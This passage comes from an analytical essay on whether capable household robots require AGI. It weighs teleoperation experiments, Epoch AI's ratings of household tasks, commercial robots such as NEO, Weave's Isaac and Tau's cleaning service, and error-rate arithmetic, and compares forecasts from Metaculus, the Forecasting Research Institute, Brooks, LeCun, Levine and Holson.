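Teleoperation is itself a remote job, which further supports the argument. An AGI that could do every job a person can do at a computer could, by definition, replace NEO's operator. The delay d between the first AGI and the first good household robot would then depend mostly on how fast companies could build good enough bodies.

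The limited teleoperation evidence supports the first premise. Butter-Bench's operators completed nearly all their tasks in an unfamiliar office, and Anthropic's researchers learned to push a ball with a robot dog in less than a day. People can also adapt to crude hands. Some people who lose an arm learn to farm or weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and gives almost no sense of touch.

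The usual objection is to the second premise. A 17-year-old starting driving lessons has already spent about 100,000 waking hours moving around, judging distances and watching objects fall, and the lessons add perhaps 50 more. They could be so short because the general ability to learn is powerful, or because the learner already has most of what driving requires.

Teleoperation makes this harder to judge because engineers design it to use skills that people already have. With a headset, operators reach for a cup much as they would with their own arm. To move the robot dog, they pushed a stick and the dog's software moved the legs. They didn't have to choose the forces at a humanoid's 29 joints 83 times a second, and anyone who tried would fail as completely as the language models did. The models' failure to control legs directly is therefore poor evidence that they lack general intelligence.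 We also can't infer much from people's success with a headset about whether general intelligence can learn to control a body from scratch.

The language models' ability to learn from practice is more relevant. Berman and colleagues had them plan every movement of the robot dog through an L-shaped corridor in advance, using a map and no camera. Most did badly at first, but Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run, and weaker models improved over several. On a longer and harder course, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never finished, even after 20 practice runs. In the kitchen tasks, deleting most of a model's record of its earlier steps in an attempt usually made no difference, so the models were adjusting to the last few steps and building up little lasting skill with the arm.

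A defender of Byrnes's argument can fairly reply that these models are not AGIs and that they lack, among other things, the ability to build up skill over weeks. This makes the argument harder to refute but less informative. If a machine counts as an AGI only when it learns to control new bodies as people do, then an AGI will learn quickly by definition, but we have no independent reason to expect such a machine soon.

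The defender can also accept that bodily experience matters and reply that an AGI could get it faster than a child. It could practise in thousands of simulated bodies at once, study the recordings companies already have, or train a separate controller and use it as a tool. Berman and colleagues tested a small version of the last idea by giving models four hours and a graphics chip to train a controller. The better models trained one that could get the robot dog to its feet reasonably well, but none succeeded with the humanoid. Inference Magazine suggests that automated researchers could design better training methods for robots, though it describes help from large models as easier to imagine for planning and coarse movement than for fine motor control.

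This reply is plausible, but it changes the AGI's role from controlling the robot to engineering it. The robot would still need a controller with broad sensorimotor competence. How long that controller took to build would depend partly on things that intelligence cannot entirely replace, such as recordings of hands at work, simulators that model towels accurately, and robot hands that can feel a glass start to slip.

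## Evidence from robots in use

### Vacuum cleaners and mowers

Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are the only household robots that millions of people own. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) put the combined market at about $10 billion and say it should double within five years. They take this as a sign of strong demand, since people buy these machines despite their limited abilities.

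Robot vacuums and mowers do work in which mistakes usually matter little. A vacuum that misses a patch of carpet today will probably cross it tomorrow, and it rarely has to do anything with objects except avoid them. A mower stays inside a boundary that its owner has marked with a buried wire or on a map.

The Roomba's best-known failure was driving through dog mess and spreading it around the house, which owners complained about for years. The robot could not detect the mistake, so it carried on cleaning. In 2021 its maker, iRobot, released a model with a camera and a network trained to recognise pet waste so the robot could avoid it. The robot only had to recognise one more thing, without understanding why people mind the mess. But the engineers added this ability only after the accident had happened in many homes, which is the kind of patching that Dennett described.

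### Epoch AI's ratings

Rivière and Denain looked at 14 tasks: five industrial, six household and three in navigation, which here means getting from place to place. They chose tasks that matter economically, that use skills with other applications, and that companies had demonstrated often enough to judge. For each task they considered whichever robot does it best, whatever its shape. They then assessed how reliable and fast it is, what it costs, and whether it copes with new places and objects. Their five ratings are:

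- *Early research stage*: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- *Significant limits in lab*: robots have the individual skills, but only under severe constraints.
- *Validated in lab*: robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings.
- *Pilot deployment*: robots do the real job in a small area or a limited role.
- *Production deployment*: robots do the job commercially, with proven economic value.

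None of the household tasks got either of the top two ratings.

| Household task | Rating in February 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | No commercial service handled the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Robots often failed on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen after cooking | Significant limits in lab | No robot had done the dishes, the storage and the surfaces together |
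| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Robots spilled water, and none had shown the skill on new plants |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had lifted a bag out of an indoor bin or tied it |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | No robot had made pasta or learned a new recipe from a few examples |

The ratings depend heavily on what companies chose to publish, and a company that films ten attempts can post only the best one. Rivière and Denain partly allow for this by assuming that a robot cannot cope with new conditions unless its makers have shown that it can.

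Later evidence strengthens some of these ratings but probably doesn't change any. Sunday's 99.1% success rate at folding laundry in new homes, which the assessment does not mention, brings laundry close to a pilot. Figure's Helix 2.5, which completed 56% of its attempts at three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, adds evidence about tidying. But Figure's robot put every toy in one basket, and Epoch's task requires putting clothes, books and toys in different places. In kitchens, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 followed short series of instructions in new rooms but did not clean a whole kitchen from a single request. For cooking, the main advance is that π0.7 cooked a sweet potato with coaching. Nothing published since February seems to change the assessment for plants or trash.

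*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index that robots still fail about 88% of household tasks. Comparing this number with Figure's 56% would not show a trend, because a failure rate depends on which tasks the testers include and what they count as finished.

### Why transfer is the bottleneck

Rivière and Denain identify transfer to new conditions as the main obstacle between demonstrations and useful work. A factory can keep its floor arranged around a robot, but a household buys new pans or a thicker duvet, and nobody wants to retrain a robot each time. They note that even in the two strongest tasks, companies had mostly tested new homes and new objects. The companies had not tested a nearly full dishwasher, or a plate with dried egg on it instead of fresh.

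Robots beat Benjie Holson's household challenges within months. One challenge was to unlock a door with a key, which Holson told Scientific American he had expected to need a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robot did it with cameras alone after enough demonstrations, and Holson concluded that he had "wildly underestimated" such robots. The result counts against Brooks's argument that dexterity depends on touch. However, Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on the challenges at around 52%. They also observed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that particular lock. The results are impressive as research, but few people would rely on a robot with that success rate at home.

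Transfer hardly matters if the work never varies. DYNA Robotics reported that its model folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. That is about 35 napkins an hour, roughly 60% of human speed. The company's robot then folded over 200,000 towels in three months at Monster Laundry, for ten commercial clients, and 99% of the towels passed the quality check.

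The remaining 1% would be about 2,000 towels, but a laundry can put a badly folded towel back on the pile. The clients also send the same kinds of towel every day. DYNA's robot therefore shows that a robot with narrow competence can earn money folding soft, floppy material, which engineers long considered among the hardest things for a robot to handle. The company has also shown its robot folding shirts, including some that were new to it, but its commercial work consists of towels and napkins.

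### NEO and its remote experts

1X began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. In a press release on 30 April 2026, 1X (2026) announced that its Californian factory had started full-scale production and could build 10,000 robots a year. The company said it had received more than 10,000 orders within five days of the launch, enough to fill its first year of production. The Czech technology site SMARTmania points out that each order needed only a refundable $200 deposit.

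1X sent the first NEO robots to its own laboratory and its employees' homes. On 3 November 2026, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming" and repeated the chief executive's promise that it would reach homes that year. No customer seems to have reported a delivery by then. What follows therefore mostly describes what 1X intends to sell.

*Meet NEO, the Robot Ushering In The Age of The Home Robot*, an article by 1X investor EQT, lists basic tasks that NEO should do from the first day, including opening the door to guests, fetching things and switching off the lights at night. SMARTmania reports that 1X will block cooking entirely at first. In the one well-known press trial, a person controlled everything NEO did. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that NEO will do most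 tasks autonomously later in 2026, though not very well to begin with.

When NEO can't do a chore, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who operates the robot remotely. 1X gives the example of preparing for dinner guests. The owner has to give the employee access by voice or phone, and rings of light on the robot's head change colour while the employee is in control. 1X says it blurs people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms as off limits, but the robot then never enters those rooms, so the owner has to clean them.

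These sessions also train the robot, so 1X expects it to need less help next time. To further reduce the need for experts, the company has a model that generates a short video of the task and then converts the video into movements. According to SMARTmania, when 1X presented the model in January, it took about 12 seconds to compute every five seconds of movement and had trouble with pouring.

Robots' bodies may be improving faster than their controllers. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes NEO's new hands, which have artificial tendons, touch sensing, force control and protection against water. Brooks finds that most humanoids lack these features, but Vargas concludes that the hands will be of little use for everyday chores until the robot can work reliably on its own.

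### What the rivals sell

Weave Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, has instead left out most of the body. Its first robot, Isaac 0, has a fixed base and folds a load of laundry in 30 to 90 minutes. It folds T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops alone but needs help with trousers, underwear and pillowcases, according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*. eWeek's *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* reports that when the robot meets a difficult garment or makes a mistake it can't fix, a Weave employee takes over for five to ten seconds and hands control back.

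Weave opened orders in July 2026 for Isaac 1, which adds wheels but still has no fingers (Popa, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*, 2026). It costs $7,999, or $449 a month, and is meant to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms (PYMNTS, *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*, 2026). The Gadgeteer reviewed the offer before the robot had shipped and warned that buyers would be putting a deposit on an unproven machine.

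Tau Robotics, by contrast, already sends robots into strangers' homes. It started taking bookings in San Francisco in August 2026 and charges $30 an hour, compared with an average of $85 for a human cleaner there, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek report based on Reuters. The robots vacuum, mop and wipe surfaces. With an operator's help, they also load dishwashers, change sheets and clean toilets. One customer thought the robot sprayed and wiped a surface fairly well but did less well on the bathtub.

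The line between those two groups of chores is less clear than it sounds. TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* reports that human operators guide the robots in real time throughout, with AI assisting them. According to the article, eight robots have done almost 100 cleanings in about 160 hours of work. The service is by invitation and free, in exchange for video of the whole visit. Owners cannot turn the cameras off, and Tau keeps the recordings indefinitely. Tau's service is an example of teleoperated housekeeping, which has so far been rare, and it shows that current robot hardware can clean an ordinary home, though slowly, when a person controls it.

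The start-up Flourish Robots relies on owners to train its wheeled robot, Flourish 1. The robot costs $3,555, and the company plans to deliver the first 50 in December 2026. According to Digitec's *Flourish 1*, the owner divides a chore into steps on a phone and guides the robot through it several times. This takes about 30 minutes, and the robot should be able to work alone an hour later. Flourish says nobody controls the robot remotely after that. The robot can't fold laundry, climb stairs or lift more than about 1.5 kg, and it does not decide what needs doing.

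Flourish 1's competence is very narrow, since each routine applies to only one home. Teaching the routines is an example of what Sunday calls "adaptation cost". Someone with 20 chores would spend about ten hours teaching the robot, and more after moving a cupboard. The teaching could still be worthwhile for a daily chore, such as cleaning a litter tray.

### Forty steps

Small error rates compound over long chores. Suppose clearing a table and loading the dishwasher takes 40 steps, and one mistake ruins the job. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). At 95% per step, it finishes only 13% of the time. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at $20,000. Reaching 90% on a 40-step chore requires about 99.7% reliability per step.

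These figures assume that the robot never corrects itself. If e is the chance of an error at each step, r the share of errors that the robot notices and repairs, and n the number of steps, then

P(success) = [1 − e(1 − r)]ⁿ.

With e at 1%, a robot that repairs half its errors (r at one half) raises the 67% to 82%. A robot with e at 5% also reaches 82% if it repairs nine errors in ten. A company can therefore improve its robot as much by teaching it to recover as by making its hands more precise. Real errors are less independent than the formula assumes, because a robot that fails to grip one wet glass will probably fail with the next one too.

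A robot can also ask for help, as Weave's does. A robot that does one 40-step chore a day takes 14,600 steps a year, and if it gets 99% of them right, it makes 146 errors. Suppose it repairs half of these and calls a person for about nine in ten of the rest. The person then gets about 66 calls a year, just over one a week, and about seven errors go unnoticed. A remote employee who fixes each problem in ten seconds would spend 11 minutes a year on that household.

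Noticing and handling failures mostly seems to need no general reasoning. A gripper that closes on nothing can detect that the fork has slipped, and the robot usually tries again. A network can learn to recognise a badly folded towel from pictures of good and bad ones. Amazon's warehouse arm Vulcan, which picks thousands of kinds of item, calls a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems work more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%.

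General-purpose language models may also help detect failures. Anthropic found that newer models are better at recognising when a robot policy's next movement will fail, although their supervision still somewhat reduces the policy's performance.

The seven unnoticed errors are harder to deal with. In some of them, the robot will have carried out its plan correctly, for example by putting a hand-painted bowl in the dishwasher or throwing away a drawing that was lying among the junk mail. No movement failed, so the robot can detect the error only if it knows what the object means to somebody. Greene's argument for general intelligence is strongest here. But cleaners and relatives also make such mistakes, and a robot could avoid many of them with a crude rule, such as never throwing away paper with handwriting on it. How far an owner can tolerate the rest depends on how serious they are.

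### Children, pets and hot appliances

Recovery and calls for help both take time. If a toddler reaches for the handle of a hot pan, someone has perhaps a second or two to react, and a remote expert who has to put on a headset would be too late. Rivière and Denain similarly argue that timing makes many cooking errors impossible to undo, and that the worst ones are dangerous.

In industry, engineers mostly avoid the problem by keeping people away from the robots. Vulcan works in an area without humans. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 metal parts over about 1,250 hours, but BMW put up extra barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News. A family that had to fence off its kitchen while the robot unloaded the dishwasher would lose much of the benefit.

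A robot also can't always make itself safe by stopping. A machine on wheels can stand still, but one on two legs has to keep balancing. SlashGear mentions a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected. NEO weighs about 30 kg, roughly as much as a nine-year-old child, and would be dangerous to a baby on the floor if it fell, even with its soft body. The risk of falling is a practical reason to use wheels, as Weave does, regardless of how intelligent the robot is.

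People buy and use robot mowers even though the machines rely on people to foresee these hazards. In 2021 Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 models by placing dead hedgehogs in front of them. All the mowers had to touch the animals to detect them, and none detected the smallest young ones. Manufacturers deal with children and pets largely by telling owners to keep them off the lawn, and conservationists ask owners not to run the mowers at night, when hedgehogs are about.

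Makers of home humanoids are using the same approach. 1X bans NEO from cooking, so it doesn't have to use a stove, and artificial tendons limit the force its arms can exert. A company could add a rule that the robot freezes its arms whenever a child comes within reach. Such rules require good perception, but a dog probably has enough cognition to follow most of them. They also reduce what the robot can do, since some families have a child within reach all day.

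Rules of this kind protect people from the robot's movements, but not from hazards it leaves behind. A robot might put the dishwasher tablets on a low shelf because there was space, or leave a chair under an open window. The harm comes later, when a child finds the tablets or climbs onto the chair. Recognising the danger requires an idea of what a two-year-old is likely to do, and a list of rules will miss cases. A network trained on enough homes might learn to keep tablets high up without any such idea, as Helix 2.5 learned where pillows go.

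These robots have worked too few hours for anyone to judge how safe they are. If no accident has happened in N hours, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 3/N per hour. Even if nobody was hurt in Tau's 160 hours, that would rule out only rates above about one injury every 53 hours, and a lower rate could still be far too dangerous for a home. Ten thousand NEOs working an hour a day would accumulate more than 3.6 million hours in a year, which would give a much better estimate, but the families who bought them would be exposed to the risk while it was being measured.

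### What driving suggests

People once made claims about cars much like Greene's claim about light bulbs. Steve Wozniak, who proposed the coffee test, said in 2019 that he no longer expected fully self-driving cars in his lifetime. He thought the public was wrong to expect a car that could work out unfamiliar situations as a human brain does. In July 2021 Elon Musk wrote that generalised self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI". Musk's claim is weaker than saying that self-driving needs human-level intelligence, but both men thought it required broad abilities because situations on the road vary so much.

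Driverless taxis now operate without what most people would call AGI. By February 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. The cars can only drive, but for several years they have handled many situations that their engineers never listed.

When a situation is unclear, such as which lane is open at a building site, a Waymo car sends a question to a remote human assistant. The assistant suggests an answer, while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. In a February 2026 letter to an American senator, Waymo said it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Cruise, an earlier competitor, needed far more help, and its chief executive said in 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time.

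So driverless taxis still use general intelligence, but in small amounts and from a distance. The arithmetic above suggests the same arrangement for housework, but it leaves out the risk that many calls for help will come at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that the answers came late, and some cars blocked junctions. A company with 100,000 household robots would have a similar problem on the evening of a public holiday.

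The comparison is weaker for the physical task. A car has to avoid touching anything but the road, while nearly all housework involves handling objects. Rivière and Denain give this as a reason why navigation is ahead of manipulation. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Roads also have painted lines, standard signs and a legal code, and Waymo maps each area before it offers rides there. The passenger's instruction is just an address, while instructions for housework can depend on distinctions particular to the household.

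In other ways housework is easier than driving. A car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres in a second and can kill several people with one mistake, so it has to decide at once. A robot folding towels can wait an hour for someone to help it, and the worst result is usually unfolded towels. Driving is therefore good evidence that variety alone doesn't make a task require general intelligence, and that a little remote help can cover many of the exceptions, but it doesn't show whether either is true of work done with hands.

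## What forecasts assume about robots and general intelligence

Anyone who gives a date for household robots has to assume something about AGI, because the robots could arrive with or without its help. Two people who agree on when AGI will arrive can still give very different dates for the robots.

### The chance of a robot, with and without AGI

Pick a year. Let A mean that someone has built an AGI by then, and R that someone has built a capable household robot. The chance of the robot is

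P(R) = P(A) × P(R | A) + P(no A) × P(R | no A),

where P(R | A) is the chance of the robot if AGI has arrived, and P(R | no A) is its chance if AGI has not. The formula is true whatever anyone believes about robots, so people can disagree only about the numbers that go into it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of AGI by the chosen year is 0.4, so the chance of no AGI is 0.6, and that the chance of the robot given AGI is 0.7. Someone who agrees with Greene that housework requires AGI has to set the chance of the robot without AGI to zero, and gets an overall chance of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.28. Someone who sets it to 0.4 gets 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52. The two agree on the chance of AGI and on the chance of the robot given AGI, but the second thinks the robot is nearly twice as likely as the first does.

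The formula also works backwards. If the year comes and the robot exists, the chance that AGI exists too is

P(A | R) = P(A) × P(R | A) / P(R).

| | Housework requires AGI | Housework does not require AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the robot | 28% | 52% |
| Chance of AGI if the robot appears | 0.28 / 0.28 = 100% | 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 54% |
| Chance of AGI if no robot appears | 0.12 / 0.72 ≈ 17% | 0.12 / 0.48 = 25% |

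Both people started with a 40% probability of AGI. Seeing a good home robot would raise the first person's probability to 100% and the second's only to 54%. In practice, the first person should wonder whether the assumption that housework requires AGI was wrong. Someone who initially considered the two columns equally likely would end up at 70% for AGI, and would lower their probability that housework requires AGI from 50% to 35%.

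The 0.7 accounts for the delay d, the time it takes to produce a good robot once AGI exists. For example, if AGI arrives during the ten years before the deadline, with every moment equally likely, and the robot takes another three years, the robot is ready in time in 70% of those cases. Using the same 0.7 in both columns is a simplification, because if housework doesn't require AGI, the robot might arrive before AGI does, which would raise the figure.

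A forecast also has to specify whether it is about the first capable robot or about widespread use in homes. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) assumes a sudden jump in ability that lets robots do most manual work. Companies could copy the software immediately, but they would still need factories and components to build the robots. Therefore, d would be longer for widespread use than for the first capable robot, even if the intelligence came suddenly.

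### How the definition of AGI changes the date

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many people, has two well-known questions about AGI. The harder one is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, lists four requirements for a single system:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who are trying to unmask it can send text, images and audio.
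- It assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when it has suitable robot hardware and instructions that a person could read.
- It averages 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first answer.

All four have to be true, so the date of this AGI is the latest of four dates:

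G = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

If the robot is the last part to be ready, slow robotics delays AGI by definition, however good the system is at everything else. But one successful assembly meets the requirement, so a system could qualify as AGI without being able to clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The easier question, about "weakly general AI", doesn't involve a robot. An early copy of it, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a system to pass a less demanding Turing test, score 90% on a test of common sense in reading, score well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and explore every room of an old Atari game after less than 100 hours of play.

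In October 2026 the median forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. The questions differ in their Turing tests, exams and programming requirements as well as in the model car, so the gap of three years and two months doesn't show how long forecasters expect robotics to take. The gap also changes quickly. A year earlier it was more than five and a half years, with medians of October 2027 and June 2033, according to the page for the easier question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

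The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) only by non-physical work. An AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. The institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. The median year for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, was 2047.

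Those years assume that AGI arrives this century, so the unconditional years are later. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% roughly in the late 2050s. On the same assumption, their 25% conditional chance by 2039 becomes an overall chance of about 20%. Putting these figures into the formula would give a very different P(A) for the 2030s than using the Metaculus forecast, which has a median of 2030 for the general system.

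The meaning of the claim that housework requires AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. Under the institute's definition, the claim implies that nobody can build a robot to unload a dishwasher until a machine outperforms nine out of ten tax lawyers at tax law, which I doubt anyone believes. If the definition includes physical work, the claim is more plausible but less informative, because housework is then part of what an AGI must be able to do.

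### What forecasters say about the robot itself

In October 2025, the median forecast of 53 people on Metaculus for a reliable, general household robot was August 2032, ten months before the median at the time for the general AI system. If everyone had assumed that the robot requires such a system, its median could not have come first. This is only weak evidence of what people assumed, because a much larger group of about 1,800 people had answered the question about general AI, and the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either date.

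In December 2025, Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* gave a 49% chance of such a robot before 2030. The Metaculus forecasts for the general AI system implied about a 30% chance of that system by the same date. Anyone who accepts the 30% and thinks the robot requires such a system can't give the robot more than 30%, so the 49% must come from people who reject at least one of those claims.

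Metaculus also has a forecast for a task close to the model car. In June 2026, the median for *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, from only 19 forecasters. The page lists standard parts as a reason to expect the robots sooner and the need for millimetre precision with several components at once as a reason for delay, and neither has much to do with reasoning.

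### Erdil, Levine, Brooks and LeCun

Erdil's forecast gives an order but no dates. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research relatively early, along with software engineering, writing, composing and much of the remote work of senior managers. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate. In his view, the dexterity these jobs require protects them, not the fact that they are done in person. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person too, but they don't need much dexterity.

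He bases the order on how strongly evolution has improved each skill, which he estimates roughly from how much people differ in it. People should differ little in a skill that evolution has greatly improved, so a wide gap between the best people and the average suggests that the skill will be automated early. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, while nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. He warns that this measure is imperfect and that it requires comparing people with equal training. He doesn't mention housework, but most adults can load a dishwasher about equally well, so his method implies that this task would be automated late.

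Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects home robots much sooner. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his median date for a robot that could run a house by itself was 2030. He thinks robots can start by being useful enough to deploy in limited jobs, and that they will learn to do more from the experience they collect there. He also argues that a robot handling objects can usually correct a mistake and learn from it, which a self-driving car often can't.

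*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from Levine's company Physical Intelligence, explains more fully why this could work. It attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data. People don't write down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan, partly because everyone already knows and partly because nobody can put it into words, so a model can't learn it from the web. Engineers therefore have to record physical skills, but the company thinks that once they have recorded a varied enough set, a robot can learn each further skill with little data. If that is right, progress should speed up as the set grows. The company sells this approach to investors, so Levine's predicted date deserves some caution, though the same reasoning would explain why pretraining helped so much in Figure's and Toyota's experiments.

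Brooks is far more pessimistic. Humanoid makers plan for robots that can take over people's manual jobs and do them equally well for less money, and Brooks calls the belief that this will happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Besides his argument about touch, he makes a more general argument in another essay that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He describes a Waymo taxi that left him somewhere other than his house, even though he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

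On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions, and, unusually for a forecaster, he reviews them every January. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026, and that no affordable version would be on sale before 2035. He did not expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030, or a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. In his January 2026 review, he added that robots in use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

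No robot has clearly beaten these dates so far. Figure's test in 30 homes comes closest, but it covered three chores rather than getting around the whole house, and it took place in 2026, which Brooks's first date allows. "Not before" predictions are also fairly safe, since only an early arrival can refute them. If dexterous hands took until 2060, the prediction of "not before 2030" would still be correct.

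LeCun infers from what robots can't do that human-level AI is far off. He has said for years that no machine understands the physical world as well as a house cat, and he concludes that it makes little sense to worry yet about controlling machines smarter than people. Erdil could accept LeCun's claim about the cat and still expect machines to do research before they can fix a sink.

### Whether clumsy robots mean that AGI is far off

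LeCun's conclusion depends on the assumption, shared by many AGI sceptics, that machines must reach a cat's level before they can reach ours. This is true by definition if human-level AI includes everything people do with their bodies. The causal claim that reasoning can't get far without an understanding of the physical world is less obvious.

Developments over the last two years have tested the second version. Physical Intelligence noted in December 2025 that language models could solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't write down the answer with a pencil. METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress in software more precisely by estimating the longest task that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record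 was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with an estimate of 3.1 hours.

Home robots also improved over the same period, but not enough to explain any of this. A prediction in 2024, based on the state of robots, that machines would soon stop improving at mathematics and programming would have been badly wrong. Erdil's prediction from about that time looks much more accurate.

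LeCun can reasonably reply that machines can check many of their answers in mathematics and programming, but not in most human work. A model might therefore prove theorems and still fail at running a school because it lacks the common sense that would also help it in a kitchen. I don't think the evidence rules this out, but it does show that reasoning can improve a great deal before robots catch up, so robots' clumsiness is a poor guide to how much reasoning will improve.

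Robots might also be evidence about how well machines learn. Even after extensive pretraining, Physical Intelligence's robot needed about eight hours of recordings to learn to turn a sock inside out, so it seems to lack some of the learning ability that general intelligence requires. But language models have kept improving even though they also need far more data than a person does.

The invented numbers show how much depends on what one expects to happen after AGI. In the second column of the table, the absence of a robot lowered the chance of AGI from 40% to 25%. Suppose instead that bodies take a long time to build, so that the chance of a robot given AGI is 0.45 rather than 0.7. The chance of AGI with no robot in sight is then

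(0.4 × 0.55) / (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 38%,

which is hardly any change. People who expect an AGI to master new bodies quickly should therefore take the lack of good robots more seriously than people who expect a long delay.

### Holson's list

Benjie Holson made one of the few forecasts about robots that are specific enough to be proved wrong within a year. In September 2025, his *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set 15 tasks that he thought robots couldn't do with existing methods, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. A robot had to work autonomously, in a single uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

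Holson told Scientific American that he had expected robots to do some of the list's bronze tasks in the first month or two, the silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. He thought hanging up a dress shirt was 3 to 10 years away. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October 2025, for a robot that opened a door with a round knob and went through it in 18 seconds.

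Physical Intelligence published its attempt on 22 December 2025. It fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, a predecessor of π0.7, separately for each task, using less than nine hours of data for most tasks.

| Event | Gold task | Physical Intelligence's result |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door that has to be pulled open | Done |
| Laundry | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out | Not attempted, because the gripper doesn't fit in the sleeve. The robot turned a sock inside out for silver |
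| Tools | Pick out a key and unlock a door | Done, but the robot took the key from a table instead of being handed it |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange by hand | Done only with a metal tool, which breaks the rules. The robot used a dog-waste bag for silver |
| Wet work | Wash a greasy pan | Done |

By Scientific American's count, the company completed 11 of the 15 tasks. Holson later estimated that he had been too pessimistic by about a year and three months. He had also misjudged what several tasks required, including the one with the key. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as saying he had thought that spreading peanut butter needed force feedback and that turning a sock needed a hand with many fingers. The robot did both with cameras and pincers. Holson now thinks a camera near the fingers can show force indirectly, for example by how far the knife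 squashes the bread.

A completed task here means the robot did it on video at least once. Besides the average success rate of 52%, the company reports that the robot got 72% of the way through a task on average. It says further training could have made the robot more reliable, and that the work was not a focused research project.

The company also tested a vision-language model that was fine-tuned on the same tasks, but without the pretraining on robot data. It completed none of them and got only 9% of the way on average. The model had learned a great deal from the web, presumably including what keys and peanut butter are for, but this knowledge was nearly useless without physical experience. None of the successes required anything like AGI, so the results are a reason to raise P(R | no A), but only slightly, because the company trained for each task separately and gave little evidence that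 the skills transfer. Holson warned that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

In early 2026 he cut his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, which means about 2032 at the earliest. That is close to the Metaculus median, although a median is a middle estimate rather than an earliest date. He didn't cut his forecast further because a product can take many years to follow a video. He pointed out that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

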